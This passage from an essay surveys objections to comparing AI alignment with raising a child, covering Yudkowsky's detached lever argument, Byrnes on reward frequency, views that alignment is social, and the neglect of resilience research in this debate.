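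The best-known objection is much older and comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Read the Sequences' *Detached Lever Fallacy*, he compares a loving upbringing to a lever on the bridge of a spaceship. If someone pries off the lever and carries it to another ship, it does nothing, because the machinery stayed behind. Children respond to kindness with kindness because evolution built that response into them. Yudkowsky adds that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that an animal with a permanent thick coat needs, plus a way of sensing the cold. So a programmer who could build an AI that became kind when its parents were kind could more easily build one that was simply kind.

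This is a strong argument against raising a blank machine in a nice family. It applies less well to language models, which learn from a huge amount of writing by people who do have the machinery. A model can learn from that text how people who have been treated well tend to talk and act, and a few good examples can then bring out that pattern. Midtraining experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI had different results on whether the pattern holds up in unfamiliar situations.

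Byrnes makes a different objection in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, about how much reward a parent can give. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get an inner reward for them 3,000 times a day, each time for exactly the right thought. A parent's praise might come a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even like it. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a little outside guidance is at a great disadvantage against the child's own nature. AI developers have an advantage over parents because they set the reward themselves, but they still can't aim it at thoughts as precisely as the brain does.

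Other writers doubt that upbringing is the right focus. *Alignment is social* (2025) treats getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of every human society. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems. Neighbours, employers and the police help keep even a well-raised adult honest. The Kauai teenagers who recovered through the armed forces, a community college or a church give this view some support.

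The comparison can also serve as a warning. *Analogy of AI Alignment as Raising a Child* compares AI alignment to a Mormon family trying to raise Mormon children, which sometimes fails however hard the parents try.

None of these writers argues from resilience research. Yudkowsky comes closest, noting that although people abused as children are much more likely to abuse their own, a good many "break the loop" and become decent adults. He offers this as another sign that people do not simply copy what they see, but does not develop the point. Byrnes explicitly sets aside flagrant abuse and neglect, and Gopnik writes about care that mostly goes well. Children who grew up with mostly bad examples and one good one hardly appear in the debate, though they would make the most interesting comparison with a model trained on the web.
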